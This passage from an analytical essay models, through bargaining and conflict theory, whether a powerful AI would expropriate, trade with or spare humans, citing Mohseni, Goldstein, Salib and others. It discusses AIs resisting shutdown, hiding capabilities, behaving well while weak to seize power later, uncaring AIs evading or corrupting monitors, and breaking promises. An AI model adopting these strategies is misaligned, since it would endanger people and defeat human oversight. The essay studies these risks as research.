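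Slavery also benefits the captor only if captives produce more than is needed to feed and guard them. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to take slaves, because captives produced too little beyond their own needs to be worth guarding. An AI would have the same reason not to enslave people if their work was worth less to it than the energy needed to feed them, but it might still take their land and energy.

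Thompson suggests that an AI ruler might even limit its own power, for example by capping its share of output, because people who felt secure would produce more. Olson is less hopeful about such promises because no court can overrule an absolute ruler who breaks one.

### How patient would an AI be?

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But a long-lived ruler can still lose power. Suppose an AI values next year's income as much as this year's but has a 40% chance each year of losing everything to a rival. Its effective discount factor is 0.6, below the minimum of two thirds needed in the earlier example, so this AI would seize everything while it could.

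Olson likewise argues that a king who expects to rule for only another year gains by confiscating anything worth more than the tax it would bring in that year. His subjects therefore have good reason to want him to live long.

Armed groups in Congo behaved as this theory predicts. *On the Ends of the State*, by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, studies bandits who by 2009 were taxing, running and protecting remote villages. After an international military operation made regular taxation permanently impossible for them, the same bandits began to violently seize the villagers' property. An attempt to overthrow an AI ruler might have a similar effect if it threatened the AI's future income without taking away its power to seize things now.

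Short-sighted AIs may be more dangerous for the same reason. Carlsmith and others have suggested that an AI that cares only about the near future would be less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that designing AIs this way could backfire, because an impatient AI has more reason to take everything at once. Both may be right at different stages. Short-sightedness gives a weak AI less reason to spend years gaining power, but it also gives an AI strong enough to take what it wants less reason to leave anything behind.

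### When the AI can use what it seizes

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape, and the AI is impatient. This depends on his assumption that *s*, the AI's yearly income after seizing everything, is lower than *T*, its yearly income from taxing. He assumes this because people who have lost everything have less incentive to produce, and because comparative advantage makes it worthwhile for the AI to leave tasks like zinc production to people.

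The assumption suits a warlord, who can't farm a whole province himself. But an AI might be able to run the mines and fields with its own machines, and *s* would then include everything it produced there. The table keeps *S* at 100 and *T* at 40.

| AI's income in each year after seizing everything | Discount factor it needs in order to prefer taxing |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
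| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 or more | No discount factor is high enough |

At 40, the AI earns as much by running the mines without people as by taxing them, and it also keeps the 60 it gains in the first year. Its patience therefore protects people only while their output is hard to replace. American settlers had little reason to let Native Americans stay on their land, because they mostly wanted it for their own farms, not a yearly share of what Native Americans produced on it.

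Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, similarly argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that someone could sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77 only if he values it at more than $77 and can't buy one for less elsewhere.

Greater capability doesn't have to raise *s* relative to *T*. If *S*, *T* and *s* all double, the AI needs the same patience as before. If the AI's tools make people so productive that taxing them brings in 70 instead of 40, while *S* and *s* stay at 100 and 10, the discount factor the AI needs falls from two thirds to one third. Thompson's argument is strongest for an AI that gains more by making people productive than by replacing them.

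But once *s* is higher than *T*, the long planning horizon that Thompson finds reassuring can give an AI a reason to attack. Thompson assumes that seizing always earns more than taxing in the first year. Suppose instead that fighting and rebuilding leave the AI with only 20 in that year, and that it then earns 50 a year from the mines, compared with 40 from taxing. Seizing loses it 20 at first and gains it 10 in every later year. An AI with a discount factor below two thirds would go on taxing, while a more patient one would seize everything.

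Selling on credit has the same weakness. In the earlier example, the AI could get 30 by ignoring people and 50 by buying their zinc on credit, so it needed a discount factor of 0.6. If ignoring them comes to be worth 45, it needs 0.9. Once ignoring them is worth 50 or more, the AI won't pay in advance however patient it is.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect of other work. He suggests that people could pay it to do less damage, and that they would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. In the data-centre example, switching to seawater would cost the AI 5 a year and save the town's farms 15, so any payment between 5 and 15 would benefit both sides. But the AI would accept only if the town could offer something it wanted and could not make or take for less.

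## How dependence, threats and care decide what humans get

Mohseni combines human help, human threats and the AI's care for humans in one model. We can use it to work out how much care humans would need from an AI once their help and threats matter little.

### The model

Humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Humans get a share *x* and AI gets 1 − *x*. To begin with, all humans count as one party and all AI systems as the other.

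Human welfare depends on the human share and on how much people can do with it, which is their productivity, *s*:

Human welfare = 1 − *e*<sup>−*sx*</sup>

Here *e* is about 2.718. Welfare rises from 0 towards 1 as the share of resources grows, and each extra bit adds less than the one before. Before AI, humans had all the resources and their productivity was 1, so their no-interaction baseline is 1 − *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.63. AI then makes people more productive. If their productivity rises to 3, they can reach the same 0.63 with a third of the resources. Let *x*<sub>h</sub> be the share that restores their pre-AI welfare.

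The AI's capability, *κ*, is how much it achieves towards its goal with each unit of resources. It needs human help to produce at its full rate, and humans can help only if their share of the resources, *x*, is at least *x*<sub>w</sub>, the share that keeps their workers, institutions and infrastructure going. The AI then produces *κ*(1 − *x*). If humans get less, it produces only a fraction *θ* as much, where *θ* is its independence.

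The AI's care, *α*, runs from 0 to 1:

AI's payoff = (1 − *α*) × its output + *α* × human welfare

If the two sides fail to agree, humans lose a fraction *δ* of their pre-AI welfare. The AI gets what it could produce alone with all the resources, minus any damage humans do to it. That damage is a fraction *γ* of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full human help.

Finally, the AI may bargain better than humans, for instance because it is more patient or acts faster. Its bargaining power, *p*, also runs from 0 to 1, and the two sides choose the share that maximises

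(humans' gain from agreement)<sup>1 − *p*</sup> × (AI's gain from agreement)<sup>*p*</sup>

When *p* is one half, this gives the same deal as Nash's solution. As *p* approaches 1, the AI gets the best terms that humans would still accept.

### What an AI would pay for human help

Consider an AI with no care, and leave out threats for now. Alone with all the resources, it produces *θκ*. If it gives humans a share *x* that is large enough to keep them working, it produces *κ*(1 − *x*). It gains from the deal only if

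*κ*(1 − *x*) > *θκ*

Capability cancels out, which leaves *x* < 1 − *θ*. An AI that can produce 60% of its full output alone will give up less than 40% of the resources for human help, whether its capability is 1 or 1,000.

Humans come out ahead only if their share is above *x*<sub>h</sub>, and they can work only if it is at least *x*<sub>w</sub>. So a deal that leaves both sides above their baselines exists only if

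*θ* < 1 − (the larger of *x*<sub>w</sub> and *x*<sub>h</sub>)

The table uses a human productivity of 3 and assumes that human work needs at least 5% of the resources.

| AI's independence | Upper limit on the share it would give humans | Human welfare at that limit (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0.83 |
| 67% | 33% | 0.63 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.45 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.14 |
| 100% | Nothing | 0 |

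Once independence passes two thirds, no deal that the AI would accept can make humans as well off as they were before AI.

The AI's gain from a deal, *κ*(1 − *x* − *θ*), can still grow with its capability, as in the earlier examples. But in this model human welfare depends on the share of resources that people get, and a larger output doesn't raise the limit on that share. Growth helps people only by letting them get more from each unit of resources. At a productivity of 10 they would need just a tenth of the resources, so exchange could keep them above their baseline until independence reached 90%.

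Humans may not get a good deal even when one exists. As the AI's bargaining power approaches 1, human welfare falls to the larger of their disagreement payoff and the welfare they get from the minimum share that keeps them working. If a failure to agree would leave humans with half their pre-AI welfare, their disagreement payoff is 0.32. The minimum share of 5% gives them only 0.14, so they end up with 0.32. Their welfare falls this far even if the AI can produce nothing without them, just as being needed did not protect the serfs of eastern Europe.

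Mohseni also models a hypothetical path in which the AI's capability rises from 1 to 1,000, along with its independence, its bargaining power and humans' losses from conflict. Exchange stops keeping humans above their baseline when the AI's independence reaches only about 34%. Deals that would benefit both sides exist until independence reaches two thirds, but beyond about 34% the AI's bargaining power is too great for humans to get one.

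### What humans can threaten

People can also get a larger share if they are able to damage the AI. With threats included, an AI with no care will leave humans above their baseline only if

*x*<sub>h</sub> < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*

The leverage people have from helping the AI adds to the leverage they have from threatening it. When people need a third of the resources and the AI is 90% independent, their help is worth a tenth of its potential output, so to get that third they must also be able to destroy more than 23% of that output. If the AI is fully independent, they must be able to destroy more than a third.

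Because *γ* is a fraction of the AI's output, the same amount of damage corresponds to a smaller *γ* as the AI produces more. If humans can destroy 50 units of output, a fully independent AI with a capability of 100 will give up as much as half the resources to prevent it. At a capability of 1,000, it will give up at most a twentieth.

How fast this leverage shrinks depends on the kind of damage. Wrecking one factory does a fixed amount of damage, but cutting the power to every data centre would stop the same fraction of the AI's work however productive its computers had become, so people who could still do that would keep their leverage. But a more capable AI would probably be better at protecting its power supply, and Mohseni assumes that humans' ability to do damage doesn't keep up.

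An arrangement based only on threats is not a mutualism, even if humans benefit from it, because the AI would be better off if there were no humans.

### How much care would be enough

A fully independent AI loses output on everything it leaves to humans, so only care or threats can make it leave them anything. Leave threats aside again and give the AI full bargaining power. It keeps adding to the human share as long as it values the extra human welfare more than the output it gives up. Another small unit of resources for humans costs it (1 − *α*)*κ*. At the share that restores the baseline, that unit raises human welfare by *s*/*e*, which is worth *αs*/*e* to the AI. Humans therefore end up above their baseline only if

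*α* > *κ*/(*κ* + *s*/*e*)

| AI's capability | Care needed if human productivity stays at 3 | Output the AI must be willing to give up for one unit of human welfare | Care needed if human productivity grows in step with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.9 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.901 | 9 | 0.475 |
| 100 | 0.989 | 91 | 0.475 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 906 | 0.475 |

How much the AI must care about people depends on the units used to measure output and welfare, so 0.999 has no meaning by itself. The third column is easier to interpret. A more capable AI could do more with the resources people use, so it must care more about people to leave those resources to them.

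Tougher human negotiators would make little difference. However the two sides bargain, the care needed at a capability of 1,000 is at least 0.998.

The last column shows how much depends on human productivity. If human productivity grows a thousandfold along with the AI's capability, people need only one three-thousandth of the resources to be as well off as before, and the care needed doesn't rise at all. The claim that humans would need almost perfect care therefore depends on the AI having an insatiable goal and on its use for resources growing faster than human needs shrink.

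Mohseni accepts that this assumption could be false, but takes it seriously because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far. An AI with an open-ended goal, however, could use however many resources it got. If the AI's goal can be satisfied, moderate care is enough.

An AI might learn to care about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as how satisfied people report being, and it would then need to care more to have the same effect. If only half of that measure reflects people's actual welfare, a care level of 0.9 for the measure has the same effect as a care level of 0.82 for welfare itself.

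People may value being able to correct an AI as well as what they consume. An AI with its own goal has a reason to resist correction, so it must care somewhat about people before it will accept their control, even if its goal is easy to satisfy. The more often people would use that control to change what the AI does, the more it must care about them.

### What the model predicts across many settings

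Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. Capability ranged from 1 to 10,000 and human productivity from 1.5 to 100, while independence, humans' losses from conflict and the AI's bargaining power each ranged from 0 to 1. Mohseni solved the model twice for each combination, once with a goal whose value to the AI grows with its capability and once with a goal whose value doesn't.

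| What keeps both sides above their baselines | Value of the goal grows with capability | Value of the goal does not grow |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange alone | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Care below 0.9 | 21.1% | 63.2% |
| Care from 0.9 to 0.9999 | 41.9% | 0% |
| More care than 0.9999 | 0.2% | 0% |

A deal that was good for both sides without any care existed at 62.3% of the points, but humans got such a deal at only 36.8%. At the other points where one existed, the AI's bargaining power kept humans from getting it.

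The 36.8% figure depends on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so it is not the probability that exchange will be enough to protect people. The calculation gives 10% independence as much weight as 90%, although the argument is that the world is moving from the first towards the second. It also varies the parameters separately, whereas under the argument several of them should rise together.

In the same calculation, exchange is enough at 99.6% of points where independence, losses from conflict and the AI's bargaining power are all low, but at only 4.1% of points where all three are high. In the region where all three are high, the median care needed is 0.984 if the value of the goal grows with capability and 0.511 if it doesn't.

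These comparisons are more informative than the overall percentage, and they don't depend much on using Nash's solution. When Mohseni used two other standard ways to divide the gains, the median care needed by humans facing a highly independent AI stayed between 0.96 and 0.97.

### Rival AIs and rival humans

Competition among AIs can raise the human share no higher than the value of human help, which is 1 − *θ* in this model. At 90% independence, that limit is a tenth of the resources, however many AIs are bidding.

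Competition among humans does more damage. Groups that can supply the same thing undercut one another, as the two towns did, until each gets only its disagreement payoff. This can happen even when the AI can't produce anything without what they supply. People keep their leverage only if they control something the AI can't get elsewhere, or if all the suppliers act together.

Control of advanced chips might be that kind of chokepoint, but it would give leverage to whoever held it, not to people in general. In Mohseni's worked example, an elite of 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. The elite needs no care from the AI until the AI's independence passes 92%. The other 95% need a care level of 0.81 when independence is 50%, and 0.96 when it is 90%. Humans could therefore be better off on average than before AI, even if most were worse off.

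Much of that gap comes from the example's assumptions that ordinary people bargain less well than the elite and lose more from conflict. If ordinary people had the elite's figures for both, they would need no care at 50% independence. The assumption about bargaining is reasonable if the AI can easily replace one ordinary worker with another, but the exact numbers mean little.

### Which AIs spread

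Even if developers build an AI that cares enough about humans, its successors may not. An AI that leaves a third of its resources to humans has less left for copying itself than one that keeps everything. If AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep, the uncaring kind spreads unless someone catches and penalises it often enough.

Uncaring AIs take over if the share of resources they lose to penalties, on average, is smaller than the share that caring AIs give to humans. This average loss is the chance of being caught multiplied by the fraction of resources then lost. With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of half its resources, an uncaring AI loses 25% on average, while a caring one gives away 33%, so the uncaring AIs take over. Raising the chance of detection to 80% raises the average loss to 40%, and the uncaring AIs die out.

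That second result becomes fragile if AIs do the monitoring, because each uncaring AI that joins the monitors makes detection less likely. In the same example, caring AIs win as long as the uncaring share of the population stays below a sixth, but lose if it ever rises above that. Detection may also get harder as AIs become more capable, since an AI that expects people to halt it has a reason to hide its abilities.

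When several AIs care about people, each would rather have another AI support human welfare, and those that spend resources on it grow more slowly. Mohseni proves that even if some AIs are generous, a single AI with resources that cares too little is enough to make the human share eventually fall to the level that only restores pre-AI welfare, or lower.

All of this assumes that AIs which keep more resources spread faster. That assumption would fit AIs that buy their own computing. At present, developers and customers decide which models to copy, and they have reason to drop one that works against them. Mohseni counts this as a sanction too, and compares it to domestication. This selection protects people as long as developers can tell which models care about people and want those models.

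### If AI stays a tool

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, whom Mohseni cites, holds that even very intelligent AI systems will remain subservient because humans will set their goals. If he is right, the stronger party in the model is whoever controls the AI, and *α* is how much those people care about everyone else.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how ordinary people could lose their position this way even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the second reason because we have never seen a society that could run without people.

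Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Around 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies have mostly had to hire people and sell to them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to represent its citizens. If people lost their wages, companies would have less reason to make what people wanted.

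Nobody would need to intend this result. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to faster rivals that let AI decide. Workers would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, and employers would stop paying for the training, so people would become less useful even before AI could replace them. Companies made rich by AI could also use their money to influence governments and public opinion, making governments less likely to protect workers.

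Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay prosperous, perhaps through shares or government payments, but have less and less say over the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can't meet their basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because no one finds it profitable to maintain the supply chains they rely on. Only absolute disempowerment clearly leaves people materially worse off than before AI, but relative disempowerment takes away much of the leverage they could use to prevent it.

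Political scientists have found some support for this mechanism: governments that depend little on taxes, often because they have oil, tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The argument is weaker on timing, because people who lost their jobs would still have votes, and might use them to tax AI or slow its spread while governments still needed human officials and soldiers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

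### How independent is AI today?

The strongest objection to applying Mohseni's results is that AI may never become independent enough. If new tasks for humans keep appearing, as they have after earlier waves of automation, an AI could become vastly more capable and still need people. Mohseni concedes this. The model assumes that independence rises with capability, which current evidence can test better than it can test the model's other assumptions.

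Some of the new tasks that people hope for would give an uncaring AI nothing it wants. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects people's interest in one another to give them a lasting advantage over AI. That could keep human performers and carers employed, but their employers would be other humans, not the AI.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI does itself. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), up from below 1% in February (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). "Leading" means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone. Copies of Claude rated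 the tasks, so the estimate may contain errors that a human rater would not have made.

AI's help seems to make a real difference to AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary of the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

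Researchers disagree about how much AI has contributed to this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that researchers' work must have sped up about tenfold to double overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance doesn't increase. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company with faster researchers would also give them more computing power for experiments. Counting that increase separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

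However, neither figure measures independence. Taking tractors away from farmers might cut their harvest by well over 90%, even though tractors can't harvest anything without farmers. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, makes this comparison on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and proposes asking instead how much output would fall if all humans vanished, which is almost exactly what *θ* measures.

Cotra calls AI *adequate* in a field once it can make any progress without people, which means an independence just above zero. She thinks AI has probably not reached that point in AI research, and that teams of AI agents left to themselves would get hopelessly stuck within weeks. But she wouldn't be shocked if it had, and she expects it to within a couple of years. She has defined AI research as fully automated when progress would slow by less than 25% if a company fired its technical staff. That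 corresponds to an independence above 75%, which is past the two-thirds limit in the example.

If she is right, AI's independence in research is still close to zero, even though it already leads a quarter of the work at one leading company. That independence could then rise quickly, because the agents would need to get past only the few steps where they now get stuck. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Anthropic's research will be nearly fully automated by the end of 2027.

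So far, more capable AI has increased demand for the skilled workers who build data centres. Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026) report in *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* that data centres need so many electricians and other skilled workers that they are worsening a shortage and driving up wages. In states where data-centre construction is booming, pay for skilled trades is growing faster in that sector than in homebuilding, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*. The benefits go mainly to people with scarce skills, while home buyers compete with data centres for the same builders.

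In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robotics, debate when AI could do all of this for itself, including running the mines, power stations and chip factories. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee points to practical obstacles. Robots' hands are still clumsy, and a robot that breaks down every week is too expensive to use widely. Much of what chip workers know is not written down, so if they all disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that the main problem with today's robots is their software, which is improving quickly. She also expects companies to train AI on the skills that are bottlenecks in chip production, because that would be very profitable.

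How independent an AI is therefore depends on how long it would have to manage alone. An AI that could do its own research but not replace worn-out chips might manage without people in a short dispute and still need them in a long one. If only humans can do even one essential job in the supply chain, the AI's long-run independence stays near zero.

But people can lose their leverage before AI stops needing them. Cotra and Lee discuss a halfway stage in which people wearing cameras and earpieces do physical jobs by following an AI's spoken instructions. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before AI is self-sufficient. He believes it would take tens of millions of people, and hopes they would refuse. But that is only about one person in a hundred. If almost anyone could do the work by following instructions, the AI could replace those who refused, and competition among the rest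 would push their pay down to what they could get without a deal with the AI.

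## Why promises made before a shift in power are hard to keep

Suppose the AI at the data centre promises to pay the town 37.5 a year indefinitely. While its robots are clumsy, it gains by paying, because it keeps 62.5 with the town's help and would make only 40 alone. If better robots later let it make 90 alone, keeping the promise would leave it 27.5 a year worse off. The townspeople can foresee this, so the promise is worth little to them even if the AI currently intends to keep it.

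This is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would gain from a lasting deal but one will later have a reason to break it. The political scientist James Fearon used the idea in 1995 to help explain why countries fight wars that leave both sides worse off, and Robert Powell developed it in 2006. A country that is losing ground to a rival may attack while it can still win, because it doesn't trust the rival to keep today's terms.

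### A war that both sides would rather avoid

Suppose humans and an AI have 100 to divide in each of two periods. They can split it peacefully or fight. A war in the first period destroys a fifth of the total for both periods, and the winner keeps the remaining 160. Humans would have a 90% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance in the second period, after the AI has grown stronger.

If they fight now, humans would get 144 on average and the AI 16. Both would do better with a deal that split the 100 available in each of the two periods, with 82 going to humans and 18 to the AI, for totals of 164 and 36. But by the second period the AI could expect 72 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 18. If the two sides then split the gains from avoiding that war, the AI would get 82 and humans 18. Even if the AI let humans have all 100 in the first period, humans would total only 118, which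 is less than the 144 they expect from fighting now. They therefore do better by fighting at once, although this destroys 40 of the 200 available.

The table shows how the outcome depends on the size of the shift.

| Humans' chance of winning in the second period | What humans get in that period | Most they can get in total without a war | Average from fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
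| 90% | 82 | 182 | 144 | Peace is possible |
| 60% | 58 | 158 | 144 | Peace is possible |
| 40% | 42 | 142 | 144 | Humans fight now |
| 10% | 18 | 118 | 144 | Humans fight now |

The AI can make up for a small shift in power by being generous in the first period, but it has too little to offer in advance to make up for a large one. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that bargaining can still prevent war if power shifts smoothly, and that sudden jumps are more dangerous.

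Humans might act early without starting a war, by switching an AI off or stopping its development. The AI can foresee this, which gives it a reason to act first.

### Good behaviour while weak

An AI that cares only about its own income would behave very well in the first period of this example. It could expect only 16 from fighting, but it would get 82 in the second period if it gave humans all 100 and waited. We should therefore expect great generosity both from a weak AI that cares about people and from one that doesn't but expects to grow stronger.

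An AI's early cooperation is weak evidence about its later conduct. Suppose we think an AI is equally likely to care about people or not. While it is weak, a caring AI would behave well 99% of the time, and an uncaring one 95% of the time because it fears being shut down. Seeing good behaviour would then raise the chance that the AI cares only from 50% to 51%. Bad behaviour would be much stronger evidence, raising the chance that it doesn't care from 50% to 83%.

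Good behaviour is stronger evidence that an AI cares when an uncaring AI would have had something to gain by behaving badly. If an uncaring AI would have behaved well only half the time, seeing good behaviour would raise the chance that the AI cares to 66%. The last round of Affonso's prisoner's dilemma was a small test of this kind, but people can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over to see what it does.

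### Why the problem may be worse with AI

Goldstein argues that the usual causes of war would be especially strong between humans and AI. The argument covers AI roughly as powerful as humans. It excludes much stronger systems because they would lose almost nothing by going to war.

Humans and an AI can fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win a war. Suppose a war over something worth 100 would destroy 20, leaving 80 for the winner. If humans think they have a 90% chance of winning, they will want at least 72. If the AI thinks it has a 60% chance, it will want at least 48. Together they want 120, so no split of the 100 satisfies both, even though they would have more to divide without a war.

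Humans and AI have never fought a war, so neither side has past results to go by. Scores on multiple-choice tests don't translate into odds of victory, and some weapons that work on people, such as germs, wouldn't harm software. Researchers also know little about how an AI will pursue its goals, especially in unfamiliar situations.

These points show that the outcome would be hard to predict, but two sides can be equally unsure without disagreeing. Goldstein accepts this and gives further reasons to expect disagreement. Humans and AI may analyse the same evidence differently. People who assume AI will always be obedient may treat their own victory as certain. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and a bluff is harder to expose when that strength is hard to measure.

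The other main cause is the commitment problem. AI systems improve as developers give them more data and computing power, and they sometimes gain an ability suddenly. They also increasingly help build their successors. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic suggests humans may not have long to adjust to each change.

Some of the agreements humans and AI would most want to make would themselves shift power. An AI that agrees to an off-switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, and one that humans allow to improve itself, even within limits, becomes stronger. Goldstein compares this to two countries bargaining over high ground that would give either one a military advantage, so that whichever country gets it can reopen the bargain on better terms.

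Once a war starts, the two sides may also struggle to limit it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that countries build confidence in each other's restraint around conspicuous lines, such as a shoreline or the difference between nuclear and ordinary weapons. These lines work best when both sides have something similar to lose, so that each country can spare the other's cities in the hope that its own will be spared. An AI may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return, and its data centres may stand inside human cities.

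Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, slowing their growth, and perhaps giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, so that humans and AIs would have a border to respect. Slower growth addresses the commitment problem most directly, since in the two-period example humans have no reason to fight if their chances of winning don't fall far. But an AI that wants to become stronger would see a limit on its growth as a loss, so the limit itself would give it a reason to fight.

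### Halting AI when both sides would gain by going on

Mohseni adds a second period to the bargaining model described earlier. After the first period, humans can halt the move to more capable and independent AI, and the first agreement then stays in place. If they don't halt it, the two sides make a new agreement, with the AI in a stronger position. Humans halt if they expect the new agreement to leave them worse off than the old one.

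A halt is inefficient if some division of resources in the second period would have left both sides at least as well off as halting, and one of them better off. If the AI could commit to such a division in advance, humans would let development continue. Without that commitment, both sides lose what the more capable AI could have produced.

In Mohseni's worked example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100 and human productivity from 3 to 10. The share of pre-AI welfare that humans would lose if talks failed rises from 20% to 80%. Mohseni then tests 1,681 combinations of the AI's independence and bargaining power in the second period, using 41 levels of each. If the AI doesn't care about humans, humans halt inefficiently in 65% of these combinations.

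The figure for halts rises to 86% at a care level of 0.8, although one might expect a more caring AI to make halts rarer. The two middle columns of the table, calculated from Mohseni's formulas, show why.

| AI's care | Share humans need in the second period to match the first agreement | Share a fully independent AI would give out of care alone | Combinations with an inefficient halt |
|---|---|---|---|
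| 0 | 19% | 0% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 0% | 86% |
| 0.99 | 30% | 23% | 43% |
| 0.998 | 30% | 39% | 0% |

Moderate care improves the first agreement much more than the second. With no care, the AI leaves humans about 62% of the resources in the first period. At a care level of 0.8, it leaves them everything, so they have more to lose by moving to the second period. In that period, the AI can do fifty times as much with each unit of resources, and the same level of care is too weak to make it give any up. The AI becomes much less generous even though its values haven't changed.

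Preventing every halt in this example requires a care level just above 0.995. As with Mohseni's single-period results, this level depends on the units and on the goal being insatiable, and the percentages are not probabilities. More generally, an AI that treats people well at one level of capability may not do so at the next, even if it is sincere.

Humans also need to know when to stop, and a stopping rule based only on capability rewards any AI for seeming less capable than it is.

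Mohseni concludes that people should build ways to bind an AI to an agreement while they can still halt its development. At that stage, the AI has a reason to accept the terms, because people would otherwise halt its development. But these mechanisms must still work if the AI later becomes able to outthink its enforcers.

### Many small contracts instead of one large promise

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes a way to avoid relying on one large promise. It starts from a model in which humans and an AI each choose whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

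Current law encourages this, they argue, because it treats an AI as its developer's property. A company has good reason to replace an AI whose goals differ from its own, which gives the AI good reason to resist. Threatening the AI with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down. A peace treaty wouldn't help either, because if one side broke it and won, there might be nobody left to sue and no court to hear the case.

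Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it likes. Today its owner could take the computing time back. If the AI had these rights, a court could enforce the deal, and both sides could then make another. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, more than either could get from a successful attack.

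This calculation gives future trades the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades are needed. But if the discount is large enough, no number of trades is enough. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, trading forever is worth only 3,000, and attacking is better. The same happens if the AI's gain from each trade falls by 0.1% because it is learning to do without people. However, people and AIs could make many trades at once. With 1,000 trades a year and a discount of 10% a year, trading forever is worth 30,000.

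The model also assumes that trade has no known end. If an AI knew the date when it would stop needing people, it would have no later trades to protect once that date came. Humans who also knew the date would have a reason to act before it, as in the two-period example.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that gains from trade can restrain conflict, but neither case involved one side that was about to become vastly more capable than the other.

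Even with these rights, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because each side still does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein think the law could also help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

They make an exception for AIs so powerful that they "may simply not need anything from humans" and would risk nothing by attacking. They say granting or refusing rights to such systems makes no difference. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach this point. It would need to be able to win a war while losing almost nothing, even if people destroyed their own resources to stop the AI from taking them, or have so much time, energy and computing power that it had no use for human work.

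An AI might prefer to attack well before it could win a war without losses. Suppose it holds half of the world's resources, which total 100, and trade with humans is worth another 10 to it. If a war would destroy 20 and leave the rest to the winner, an AI with a 90% chance of winning could expect 72 from fighting and only 60 from peace. Humans could still keep the peace by giving the AI at least 12 more, but they would have to give up more as its chances of winning improved.

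Rights might also help an AI grow stronger, since it could spend its earnings on computing power or weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model an AI strong enough to threaten humans would attack at once if it had no rights, so rights can delay that conflict but not hasten it. They accept that delay could be worse in some cases, because humans might have beaten the weaker AI and learned from it. They suggest recognising an AI's rights only while it doesn't use its wealth to become more dangerous. Humans would then have to enforce that condition against an AI that was growing stronger.

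### Would an AI keep its word?

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider a deal in which humans let a young AI become a superintelligence in return for its promise to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a good future for people. They argue that the AI would break the promise, because nobody could punish it by then and it probably wouldn't value honesty for its own sake.

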